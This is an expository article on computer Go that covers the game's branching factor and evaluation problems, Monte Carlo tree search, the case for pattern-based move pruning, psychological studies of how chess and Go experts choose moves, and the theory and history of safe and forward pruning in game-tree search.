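# Pattern recognition and move pruning in computer Go

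## What made Go hard for computers, and why were patterns proposed as the remedy?

Computer Go, the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play the board game Go, lagged far behind computer chess for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2014 the best Go programs still lost to professionals on the full-sized board. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh proposed in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) that programs mostly lacked strong human players' ability to recognise patterns. A program that learned such patterns might rule out most available moves before it began to calculate. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined learned patterns with calculation, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Whether that result supports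 Clark and Storkey's argument depends on what they argued and on what had made Go difficult.

### How the game works

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, starting with Black. The grid has 361 intersections, which players call points. A stone never moves once placed, but the opponent can capture it. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, and all its stones are then removed from the board. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in a corner.

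Players may not fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures something. This ban on suicide means that a group with two separate enclosed empty spaces, called eyes, is safe for the rest of the game, because the opponent cannot legally fill either one while the other is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe group is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

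Another rule prevents endless repetition. In a situation called ko, the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever. The simple ko rule forbids a move that recreates the position from the player's previous turn, so the player has to move elsewhere first, typically with a threat the opponent must answer. Stricter versions forbid recreating any earlier position.

A player may also pass, and the game ends when both do. Under Chinese scoring, each side counts its stones and the empty points they surround, while under Japanese scoring it counts the surrounded points and the stones it has captured. The two methods are almost equivalent, and under both, the player who controls more of the board wins. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. The size of this handicap is a useful measure of the gap between them, as is the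 difference in their ranks. Kyu grades fall towards 1 as a player improves, and dan grades then rise from 1.

### Too many moves

Black can open on any of 361 points. Each new stone fills one point, captures reopen some, and nearly every empty point remains a legal move. After 100 moves without a capture, 261 points are still empty, so players have hundreds of moves to choose from until late in the game. In chess, each piece can reach only a few squares. The average number of legal moves in a position, called the branching factor, is about 250 in Go and about 35 in chess.

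The difference matters because programs look ahead. They search a game tree, which has a branch for every legal move from the current position, then a branch for every reply from each new position, and so on. Each layer of the tree, one move by one player, is a ply. With a branching factor of *b*, a tree *d* plies deep has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> final positions. At four plies, that is about 1.5 million in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. For a whole game of Go, *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains* (1997) applies the same formula with a branching factor of 250 and a length of 150 moves, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup>.

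The classical way to use such a tree is minimax search. The program looks ahead to a fixed depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a rule that estimates who is winning without playing any further. It then works backwards, giving each position the highest score among its successors if the program is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is, since a good opponent will pick that one. Suppose move A allows two replies, scoring +5 and −3, and move B allows two replies, scoring +1 and +2. A is worth −3 and B is worth +1, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score, +5.

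Deep Blue searched this way at some 200 million positions per second. Michael Reiss, who wrote the Go program Go4++, estimated that a computer would need about 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue did in chess in three seconds. Hafner (2002) reported this estimate in *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, and added that by the middle of a game, most Go programs could evaluate only a couple of dozen positions per second.

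### No simple measure of who is ahead

That slowness came from the evaluation function. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a good idea of who is ahead, because a side that has lost its queen for nothing is almost certainly losing. In Go, the number of stones on the board is a poor guide. A position's value depends on which stones will survive and which empty areas they will control, and a distant part of the board can affect both. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *The Mystery of Go*, illustrated this with the ladder, a chase in which the attacker leaves the fleeing group one escape at a time until it runs out of room. A single defending stone in the ladder's path, far from where the chase begins, turns the capture into a disaster for the attacker.

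*Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) examines a simple way to evaluate a position. Each point counts as +1 if it holds a black stone or is empty with only black neighbours, −1 in the same cases for White, and 0 otherwise, and the score is the sum. This is quick to compute, but it is correct only once the board is so full that neither side could place another stone in the other's area. Human players stop well before then, after about 250 moves on a full-sized board, when both can see who owns what. In computer experiments with the simple count, games took about 720 moves to reach positions it could judge correctly, which is further than any search could look ahead.

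A usable evaluation function therefore had to determine which groups were alive and which were dead. A dead group counts for the opponent, so mistaking a dead group covering twenty points for a live one puts the evaluation off by forty. To avoid such errors, Bouzy and Cazenave's program, Indigo, ran many small searches inside its evaluation function, for instance to check whether the opponent could cut two strings of stones apart.

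Researchers usually named both the size of the game tree and the difficulty of evaluating positions as obstacles, as Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001) did in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*, where they trained neural networks to do the evaluating. But there was some evidence that evaluation mattered more. On the 9 by 9 board that beginners often use, the game tree is smaller than that of chess, with about 10<sup>85</sup> positions against 10<sup>123</sup> in the estimates Bouzy and Cazenave used. Programs were still much weaker than people on this board. Since size could not explain that weakness, Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that evaluation was the biggest obstacle in computer Go.

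### Random games in place of judgment

The breakthrough, around 2005 and 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It estimates the worth of a position by playing quick games, called playouts, from that position to the end and counting who wins, rather than by judging the position directly. In the simplest version, both sides move at random, so the program needs to know only the rules. If random games end in a win 73 percent of the time after move A and 54 percent after move B, A is probably better.

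The search repeats four steps for as long as time allows. First, it selects a path down the tree it has built so far, preferring moves that have done well but also trying moves with few visits, whose value is still uncertain. Second, it adds one new position at the end of that path. Third, it plays out a game from there. Fourth, it updates the record of every position along the path with the win or loss and discards the rest of the playout. Over many repetitions, the tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. The program then usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 tries is more reliable evidence than 7 in 10.

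Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) made Go programs much stronger. Around 2000, Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong player, gave Many Faces of Go, a leading program of the older kind, a handicap of twenty-nine stones and still won. In 2013 the MCTS program CrazyStone beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional of the highest rank, after receiving a handicap of only four stones. Clark and Storkey placed CrazyStone, Pachi and Fuego at the level of very strong amateurs. On the 9-by-9 board, the best programs were by then as strong as the best humans, and Fuego had beaten the professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap in 2009.

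By then Müller had become one of Fuego's developers. In July 2014, he, Jonathan Schaeffer and Akihiro Kishimoto explained the program's success in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* They concluded that randomness with "a dash of knowledge" would eventually be enough to match the masters. They meant modest knowledge, such as a table of 3×3 patterns of stones that steered the playouts towards natural replies.

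The full-sized board remained out of reach, though, and the number of moves was again a problem. MCTS learns to neglect bad moves only by running playouts on them, and it has to do so again at each new position it explores. Programmers partly solved this with rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which credits every point where the winner of a playout put a stone, no matter when the stone was placed. RAVE gives a program a rough estimate of a move it has scarcely tried, but it can't provide one before any playouts have been run.

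### The argument for patterns

A human expert seems to have just such an opinion. Clark and Storkey built their case on this, and it comes apart into four steps:

1. Expert players rely heavily on patterns. They see at a glance which moves deserve thought and which areas each side is likely to control, without imagining future positions. (A claim about people.)
2. Typical Go programs simulate thousands of future positions and make minimal use of patterns. (A claim about algorithms.)
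3. Pattern recognition might therefore be the missing element that would close the gap between programs and people. (A conjecture, drawn from the contrast between experts and programs.)
4. In particular, a program might discard most moves on the strength of learned patterns and think ahead only about the few that remain. (A proposal about algorithms, and in 2014 also a conjecture: the pair trained a network to predict experts' moves but did not connect it to a search.)

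The claim about algorithms is roughly right for its date, but patterns were not new. Goliath, which won the main international computer Go tournament three years running from 1989, used them intensively to suggest moves. The prospect of programs learning the patterns was new. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of adjustable weights, had recently come close to human performance at recognising images and speech, and Clark and Storkey hoped for the same in Go.

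Experts and programs differ in many ways, so experts' reliance on patterns does not by itself show that the lack of them was holding programs back. Early chess programmers also tried to make machines play as people do, as Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto recalled in IEEE Spectrum, but they had little success, and fast search with a fairly crude evaluation function won instead. The case for patterns therefore needs a reason why the human method should work in Go when it did not in chess. Clark and Storkey offered Go's branching factor as that reason.

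This reason is plausible because once programs used playouts to evaluate positions, they caught up with people on the 9 by 9 board but not on the 19 by 19 board, as one would expect if the number of moves was now the main difficulty. But the length of games on the large board could also contribute to the gap. Longer games give a random playout more moves in which to go wrong, and discarding candidate moves in the tree does not address that. Experts' sense of who will control which area would help with this problem, but the pruning proposal does not use it.

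"Discard" can also mean two different things. Clark and Storkey first describe a system that eliminates most candidates outright, which is hard pruning because the search can never return to a discarded move. As a practical next step, they suggest using the network's probabilities as priors to decide which moves an MCTS program considers first. This is soft pruning, and it keeps the unlikely moves available, so the search has a chance to correct the network's mistakes.

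Parts of the argument are much older than 2014. Good thought the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", and observed that experienced players often cannot explain to a beginner why one move is better than another. He wrote that a programmer would have to formalise that judgment or design a program that learned. Bouzy and Cazenave wanted to reverse the approach used in chess, putting most of the effort into evaluating positions and generating moves, and keeping tree search for verification.

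The closest forerunner of Clark and Storkey's argument, containing nearly all of it, is a remark made twelve years earlier by Daniel Bump, a Stanford mathematician who worked on the program GNU Go. He told Hafner that when a player decides which variations to consider, "your subconscious mind is pruning." Where he would look at ten variations, he said, a computer had to look at thousands, perhaps a million. This was one player's impression of his own thinking, and Bump added that even a strong player does not know how his mind works when he looks at a position. Clark and Storkey cite no study of human players to support their claim about experts.

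## Do human experts really choose their moves by recognising patterns?

Clark and Storkey's premise that experts rely on patterns could mean that recognising patterns brings only a few sensible moves to a strong player's mind, that it lets the player see who is ahead without playing on, or that it replaces calculation, so the player hardly needs to look ahead. The pruning proposal depends only on the first meaning, because the program would still calculate with the moves it kept. Most of the evidence comes from chess, which psychologists have studied far more than Go.

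### What masters think about

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, an international chess player, carried out the classic experiments between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

*Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) compared how five grandmasters and five experts, who were strong players below master level, chose a move in the same position. The grandmasters hardly looked deeper, with their longest lines averaging 6.8 plies against 6.6 for the experts. They considered slightly more first moves (4.2 against 3.4) and took less time (9.6 minutes against 12.8). Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, while none of the experts did. De Groot concluded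 that the grandmasters' advantage lay in knowing where to look, because years of experience let them see at once what kind of position they faced and what it required.

If experts choose their moves by recognising patterns, the difference between strong and weaker players should appear within seconds. In 1944 de Groot tested four players: Euwe, de Groot himself, an expert and a weaker club player. They saw a series of positions, most for ten seconds or less, and reconstructed each one from memory. Euwe and de Groot both earned 93 percent of the possible points, the expert 68 percent and the club player 51 percent.

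One of these positions had 22 pieces, and Euwe saw it for five seconds. He placed every piece correctly and mentioned one move worth considering, which was the only winning move. He also said he now believed Black was winning but would not have dared to say so a minute earlier. The move seems to have come to him almost immediately, while his judgement of the position took longer and may have involved some calculation. This is a single case from an experiment with four subjects, one of whom had designed it, but it is among the most direct evidence in the early research that an expert can find a move by recognition.

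### Chunks

De Groot's memory test left open whether masters simply have better memories. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested this by adding random positions. They gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a board and then asked them to rebuild it. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, though much less than on real ones.

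Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembers a position as a handful of chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that takes up only one place in short-term memory, much as a word is easier to remember than the same letters in a jumble. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players putting the pieces back. Consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually defended one another, stood on adjacent squares, or were of the same colour and type. When the pause was longer, most of these relations were about as common as expected by chance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a long pause as the boundary between two chunks.

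By this measure, the master's first chunk in the middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, the defensive formation around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of one colour. But the master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against the beginner's 5.3, which he should not have done if everyone's short-term memory has room for about the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be grouping chunks into something larger, or filling gaps from his general knowledge of chess.

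This experiment tested memory and did not require anyone to choose a move. A person could recognise many formations and still not know what to play. Chase and Simon believed that the same rapid perception also supplies a master's good moves, but their evidence for that was de Groot's work with players who were choosing moves.

### Evidence from Go and shogi

The method worked less well in Go. In *Skilled perception in Go*, Reitman (1976) timed a Go master and a beginner in the same way and found that no single length of pause divided either player's reconstructions into consistent chunks. According to Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, in *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, she concluded that chunks in Go overlap, whereas those in chess form a sequence or nest inside one another. This makes sense because one stone in Go can help to surround an enemy group, connect two friendly ones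 and stand in the path of a ladder. The overlap is a problem for the timing method more than for the idea that Go players recognise patterns. But it also means that a Go pattern has no obvious edge, so anyone listing the patterns a master knows has to decide where each one stops.

Burmeister and colleagues studied the choice of moves more directly. They asked players to reproduce the openings of professional games one move at a time, with a computer marking each attempt right or wrong. In one task the players had first watched the opening, while in the other they saw only its first stone and had to infer where the professionals had played next. Experienced players did better than beginners at both tasks. One very strong amateur sometimes entered a run of inferred moves without waiting for the computer's response, and got nearly all of them right.

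That is strong evidence that a master can anticipate expert moves, which is also what Clark and Storkey trained their network to do. However, the games were those of Go Seigen, one of the most studied players of the twentieth century, so a master might have remembered parts of them. The masters also described what they remembered in terms of meaning. One said he had made up a story of the game as the stones appeared, and that moves which did not fit the story stood out. So what he recognised included the purpose and order of the moves as well as the arrangement of the stones.

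Brain imaging offers another kind of evidence. Researchers at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, scanned 11 professionals and 17 amateurs, according to HealthDay, as they played shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Xiaohong Wan's *2010 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* describes two kinds of activity that appeared only in the professionals. One was in the precuneus, part of the parietal lobe, when they looked at board patterns. The other was in the caudate nucleus, deep inside the brain, when they had to produce the best next move quickly. Activity in the two areas rose and fell together.

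RIKEN also reported that the caudate activity was absent when the professionals worked on longer problems, which engaged only the cerebral cortex, as all the problems did in amateurs. Quick move choice therefore seems to be a different process from deliberate analysis. The scans can't show what the caudate nucleus contributes to the choice, or that training produced the difference between professionals and amateurs. Keiji Tanaka, one of the researchers, said the team assumed that it had, but had no scans of the professionals from before they began training.

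### How much masters calculate

Masters may also calculate more than other people. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in 1985 and 1992 that they do, and that de Groot had compared too few players to detect it. Fernand Gobet, who leans towards the recognition theory, tested this objection in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), using data on how 48 Swiss players handled the position that de Groot had given his grandmasters and experts. The group had twelve players at each of four levels, and each level spanned about 200 points on the Elo scale. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

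| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of search (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Holding was right that stronger players search more deeply. Depth grew by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points, close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness had found among weaker players in 1981. But the masters did not examine significantly more positions. They considered fewer first moves and searched each more deeply, as one would expect if recognition had already narrowed the choice. The 2011 think-aloud study *Expertise in complex decision making* again supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

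At the highest levels, players may even search less. Gobet cites an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which players had ten minutes to solve tactical positions. Players of about master strength examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster averaged only 23. Gobet's explanation is that players also judge positions by recognition, and a player who can already tell who is winning has no reason to look further. The deepest line in Gobet's own data, 23 plies, came from a Class A player who didn't reach a verdict until he got to a very simple endgame.

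This is the best argument here that players use recognition to judge moves as well as to propose them, but it is indirect, because Gobet did not measure recognition. He found that the amount of search only partly explained why stronger players chose better moves. Elo ratings accounted for 29.2 percent of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and for 17.6 percent after he allowed for search depth and the number of positions examined. Recognition could explain the remainder, but so could more accurate calculation.

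Another approach is to limit the time for calculation. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in the players' ratings, which suggests that much of the difference between stronger and weaker players depends on fast thinking. Slow thinking could still add a lot, because if everyone played far better with two hours on the clock, and by about the same amount, blitz results would predict ratings just as well. Five minutes also leaves some time for calculation, and people who recognise patterns well may calculate quickly too.

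In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley and colleagues (2012) measured the benefit of deliberation more directly by using a chess program to score the move each player first preferred and the one they finally chose. The final moves were significantly better for both experts and weaker players, on easy and hard problems. The problems were tactical and had a clear best move, which favours calculation. Still, if recognition had replaced calculation in experts, the extra time should have made little difference.

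Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, they fitted people's moves with a model that scores positions by simple patterns and also searches ahead. As players gained experience, their moves matched a deeper search. The researchers inferred this depth from the moves, and few people have spent ten years learning the patterns of this game, so the result is limited evidence about chess or Go. But it does show that people can learn to see patterns and to plan further ahead at the same time.

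Recognition can also lead players to miss better moves. Saariluoma gave chess masters positions in which they could force checkmate by either of two sequences. They usually chose the familiar one, although it took more moves. Both sequences won, so the choice didn't affect the result. But in a position where only the unfamiliar sequence works, a player who stops at the first familiar one will miss the win.

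### Can a search help to predict what people play?

If experts recognise good moves and then check them by calculation, a model that has learned only to recognise good moves should mispredict some of their choices, and search results should help correct its predictions. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) presents a system that can test this.

For chess, the system starts from Maia-3, a neural network that predicts what a person of a given rating would play. Carlson kept this network's weights fixed and took the 16 moves to which it gave the highest probabilities. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then searched those moves and scored them. A small second network used the scores and Maia-3's output to raise or lower the probability of each move. Carlson trained this second network to predict the move the person actually played, whether or not it was the best one.

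The measure of success is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the move played. Lower scores are better. The score is close to zero when the model gives every move played a probability near 1, and it rises sharply when the model gives some of them almost no chance. On games from the website Lichess, the full system reduced Maia-3's score by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for players rated 2500 to 2800. The reduction was 4.3 percent at 2800 to 2900, 12 percent at 2900 to 3000 and 22 percent above 3000. In the top group, the system's first choice was the move played 68.2 percent of the time, up from 61.1 percent for Maia-3 alone.

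Much of this pattern comes from how Carlson set up the experiment, so it is weak evidence that calculation starts to matter at about 2800. Below 2800, the system received Stockfish's scores only for rapid games, a small fraction of the total, so the tiny gain there is almost no evidence of whether those players calculate. Maia-3 itself is less reliable above 2600, because its developers put all the games of such players into a single group, with no more training data than they used for any 100-point range below it. That left more room for Stockfish's scores to improve its predictions.

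To isolate the effect of the search, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The version without the scores improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. Adding them brought a further improvement of 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6 percent for those above 3000. So the search supplied something that more training on strong players' games did not. Because both versions had less training than the full system, it remains unclear how much of the full system's 22 percent improvement comes from the search.

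Cheating could also distort the results. In the raw data for ratings above 3000, between 76 and 98 percent of the moves came from openly labelled computer accounts or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed all these accounts, which left 105 players in the top group. Any undetected cheat among them would make Stockfish look like a better guide to human thought than it is.

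The Go experiment largely avoids these two problems. Its professional games come from official tournaments. The developer of the Go program KataGo trained the experiment's starting network to imitate human players, and the network learned from professional games of different eras. Carlson used KataGo's search instead of Stockfish's and again trained paired models with and without the search results. The table shows the difference between them.

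| Players | Gain from adding search | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5 to 6 dan | −0.12% | −0.26 to 0.01 |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | +0.04% | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | +1.82% | 1.17 to 2.45 |
| Professionals, 2025 | +2.22% | 1.56 to 2.91 |

The two professional groups are the fairest comparison, since Carlson treated them alike. Their results are statistically indistinguishable, even though the earlier games were played before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. So the search isn't just detecting moves that professionals have memorised from computers.

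The evidence for a difference between professionals and amateurs is much weaker. For each professional position, KataGo searched 16 candidate moves separately with 150 visits each, or 2,400 visits in total, where a visit is one pass of the search through a move. For each amateur position, it made a single search of 100 visits, which left nearly two thirds of the candidates without a score. Carlson acknowledges the mismatch and does not treat the amateur result as proof that the effect is absent. The amateurs were also playing online, where people often play faster than in professional tournaments.

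Carlson takes the professional result as a sign of calculation, in particular the careful checking of a few candidate moves that de Groot had described. There is some support for this, since when the imitation network's top-ranked move was a mistake that lost at least a point, the professionals of 2025 avoided it 63 percent of the time, against a baseline of 38 percent. But they may have done so without calculating, by recognising at a glance a danger that the network never learned to detect. The network may not rely purely on recognition either, since networks can learn to look ahead internally to some extent. The experiment shows that a search contains information about professionals' choices that this network lacks.

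It also can't detect calculation that goes wrong. The whole gain came from positions where the professional chose the search's favourite move, and in all other positions the search results made the predictions slightly worse. An amateur who spends ten minutes reading out a fight and gets it wrong will play a move that KataGo's search doesn't help predict, just like an amateur who never read it out.

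## How much work does pruning save, and what can it lose?

A program that considered only a few moves in each position, as de Groot's grandmasters did, would calculate far less. But a program can also skip most of the tree without judging which moves look good. The value of pruning by pattern therefore depends on how much more calculation it saves, and on what the program loses when it discards a move it needed.

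### Pruning that cannot change the answer

A full search *d* plies deep with branching factor *b* scores *b*<sup>*d*</sup> final positions, or leaves. Alpha-beta pruning, an algorithm from the 1950s, skips many of them by rejecting a move without working out exactly how bad it is.

In the earlier example, move A allows replies scoring +5 and −3, and move B allows replies scoring +1 and +2. Suppose the program examines B first, finds that it is worth +1, and then examines the reply to A that scores −3. The opponent can choose that reply, so A is worth at most −3, which is less than B, and the program can drop A without examining the other reply. In a deeper search, the program tracks the score each side is already guaranteed (alpha for one side, beta for the other) and stops searching a position as soon as it finds that one side would avoid it.

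The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Had it looked first at the reply scoring +5, it would have needed to look at the second one too. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing. With the best, and an even number of plies, it examines

*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> + *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 leaves.

The two large terms count the leaves needed for two proofs. To prove that its chosen move is worth at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move of its own at each turn, but it must consider every reply. Only half the plies branch, which gives *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> leaves. To prove that no other move is worth more, it must consider all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each, which again gives *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> leaves. The two sets share one leaf, at the end of the line where both sides play their best moves, so the formula subtracts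 1.

At four plies, this reduces chess from 1.5 million leaves to 2,449 and Go from 3.9 billion to 124,999. Chess programs came close to this ideal in practice. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues tested strong chess, checkers and Othello programs in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994). In positions where one good move let the program stop searching, the first move tried was good enough more than 90 to 95 percent of the time away from the leaves. Near the leaves, the rate was roughly 90 percent in chess and checkers and 75 percent in Othello. Much of this success came from searching repeatedly, one ply deeper each time, and trying the best move from the previous search first.

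Learned patterns can therefore be used without risk to order the moves that alpha-beta tries. A move predictor gives each legal move the probability that an expert would play it, and the search tries the most probable moves first. If the predictor ranks the best move two-hundredth, the search takes longer but reaches the same answer. Even with perfect ordering, a four-ply search with 250 moves at each position has to examine at least 124,999 leaves. To save more, the program has to leave out moves that it hasn't refuted.

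### Pruning by judgement

Suppose the predictor keeps ten moves in each position and discards the other 240. A four-ply search then has 10<sup>4</sup>, or 10,000, leaves. If the program searches as many leaves as the unpruned four-ply search, 3.9 billion, it can look between nine and ten plies ahead, since 10<sup>9</sup> is one billion and 10<sup>10</sup> is ten billion.

| Search | Leaves at four plies | Complete plies within 3.9 billion leaves |
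|---|---|---|
| All 250 moves | 3,906,250,000 | 4 |
| All 250 moves, alpha-beta with perfect ordering | 124,999 | almost 7 |
| Ten moves | 10,000 | 9 |
| Ten moves, alpha-beta with perfect ordering | 199 | 18 |

Move pruning and alpha-beta can be used together. Keeping ten moves out of 250 at each position lets a search go about 2.4 times as deep for the same number of leaves, with or without alpha-beta, because 250 is roughly 10<sup>2.4</sup>. This estimate leaves out the time the predictor needs to choose the ten moves, which could use up much of the gain if the predictor is slow.

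Unlike alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can change the result of the search. Suppose the predictor keeps the needed move 94 percent of the time at each ply, a figure taken from the deep networks of 2014. If the chances are independent, it keeps every move in a line of ten needed moves with probability 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or about 54 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, it would have to keep the needed move about 99 percent of the time at each ply.

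The 54 percent figure is too pessimistic in some respects. Several moves are often good enough, so losing one of them does little harm. The errors are also not independent. If the predictor fails mostly in certain kinds of position, its errors cluster in a few lines, and more lines survive intact. In the extreme case, where each line contains either no errors or an error at every ply, 94 percent of lines would survive.

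But this clustering also means the predictor could be much less accurate than its average in the positions that decide a game. An expert may win by finding a move that would be bad in almost any similar position, and a predictor trained on typical play is likely to discard it. Starting a new search on the next turn doesn't help, because the same predictor will reject the same move when the position arises on the board.

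### Why missing the opponent's move is worse

The 54 percent figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of omission. If the predictor discards one of the program's own good moves, the program underrates that line and may play a worse move. If it discards an opponent's good reply, the program overrates the line and may choose it. In the example above, A is a mistake because of the reply that scores −3. Without that reply, A appears to be worth +5 and the program plays it.

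Lim and Lee (2006) proved a general version of this in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*. When a search discards only the program's own moves, scores can be too low but never too high, so the search can't rank a bad move above a better one that it has scored correctly. When it discards only the opponent's moves, scores can be too high, and the search may choose even the worst move.

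They also simulated the effect on a million random trees for each set-up, with five moves in every position. The search discarded three of the five at random, either on the program's turns or on the opponent's. It almost never chose the worst or second-worst first move when the program's own moves were discarded, but did so much more often when the opponent's were. The discards were random, so the simulation doesn't show how often a good predictor would cause such mistakes, but it suggests keeping more candidates for the opponent than for the program.

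A ten-move search also depends on many replies outside its main line. Suppose one of the ten first moves is good and each of the other nine has a single refutation. If the predictor keeps each refutation 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all nine only 57 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one bad move looks better than it is. The actual rate may be lower than 94 percent, because experts seldom play the bad moves and their games therefore contain few examples of the refutations. A search has to consider such positions constantly.

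Lim and Lee also examined the effect of search depth. Minimax absorbs many errors, because a wrong score in one position often leaves the choice above it unchanged. In their analysis, the chance that a single randomly placed error affects the score two plies higher is at most 1/*b*. But a deeper tree has many more positions, and at a constant error rate the number of errors grows faster than minimax can absorb them. Lim and Lee therefore recommended pruning more aggressively near the start of the search and more cautiously near the leaves. This makes it harder to save work, since most positions are near the leaves.

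### Selective search in chess

Chess programmers faced the same choice long before Go programmers did. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) distinguished two strategies. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, while a type B program selects the moves worth exploring and follows forcing lines, such as a series of captures, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

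Shannon thought type A would be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations. At a million per second, which he considered very optimistic, a program would need more than 16 minutes for each move. He did not take alpha-beta into account, which with perfect move ordering would reduce the billion evaluations to about 54,000 and the time to about a twentieth of a second. Safe pruning therefore removed part of his case for selecting moves by judgement.

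For type B, he proposed a function that would score each move before the program explored it. Checks, captures and attacks would score highly. The standard for exploring a move would become stricter as the search went deeper, whereas Lim and Lee later recommended the reverse. He warned that the function should not discard moves that "merely look bad at first sight". A move that lets the opponent take a piece may be very strong if the opponent loses the game by taking it.

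Shannon wrote that a chess master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that recognising one directs the master's calculations towards promising lines. He believed that a program could do the same and would be much more efficient as a result. But someone would have to define every situation exactly, with all its exceptions, whereas a person could grasp the general idea from one or two examples. A program that learns from games, as Clark and Storkey proposed for Go, doesn't need those definitions written by hand.

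Early chess programs followed type B, with poor results. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, explained that these programs often missed good moves because they expanded only a few plausible ones. Smith and Nau (1994), in *An Analysis of Forward Pruning*, found the poor results puzzling because people seem to prune in much the same way.

The chess program Chess, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University, won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, with a selective search. Its selection was crude, because it chose candidate moves with the same primitive evaluation function that it used to score the leaves. It could therefore discard a sacrifice that scored badly before searching the moves that made it work. In 1973 the pair rewrote the program and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width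 searching", according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. The new version won that year's championship and four more by 1979, as well as the 1977 world computer championship.

The rewrite is not a clean comparison of the two strategies, because the new program had other improvements, including a table of positions it had already searched. The old code was also so disorganised that its programmers had trouble finding the evaluation function in it. But full-width search had the further advantage of becoming reliably stronger with more computing power, as Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's creators, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). Slate and Atkin thought their program played at the level of a typical keen tournament player, rated 1400 to 1600. On a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. In later measurements, each extra ply added 200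 to 300 rating points.

### How selective search returned

Selective methods stayed in use, and the best chess programs came to rely on them heavily. According to Marsland and Björnsson, null-move pruning was the most common of these methods by 1997. Before examining the moves in a position, the program uses a shallower search than usual to test what would happen if it passed, giving the opponent two moves in a row. If its position is still good enough that the opponent would avoid this line, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching the position.

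This pruning is not safe in the way that alpha-beta is. The shallower search may miss a slow threat. In some chess positions, called zugzwang, every legal move makes things worse, so a player would be better off passing. But the program does run a small search before it cuts anything off, whereas the old selection rejected moves on appearance alone.

The effective branching factor, the number by which the work multiplies when a search goes one ply deeper, reflects the combined effect of such methods. For perfectly ordered alpha-beta in chess, it is about 5.9, the square root of 35. Laskos (2013), in *Branching Factor of top engines*, measured an average of 1.86 over 30 middlegame positions for the program Houdini 3. For Stockfish 3, it was 1.51 at 17 plies and 1.65 at 18.

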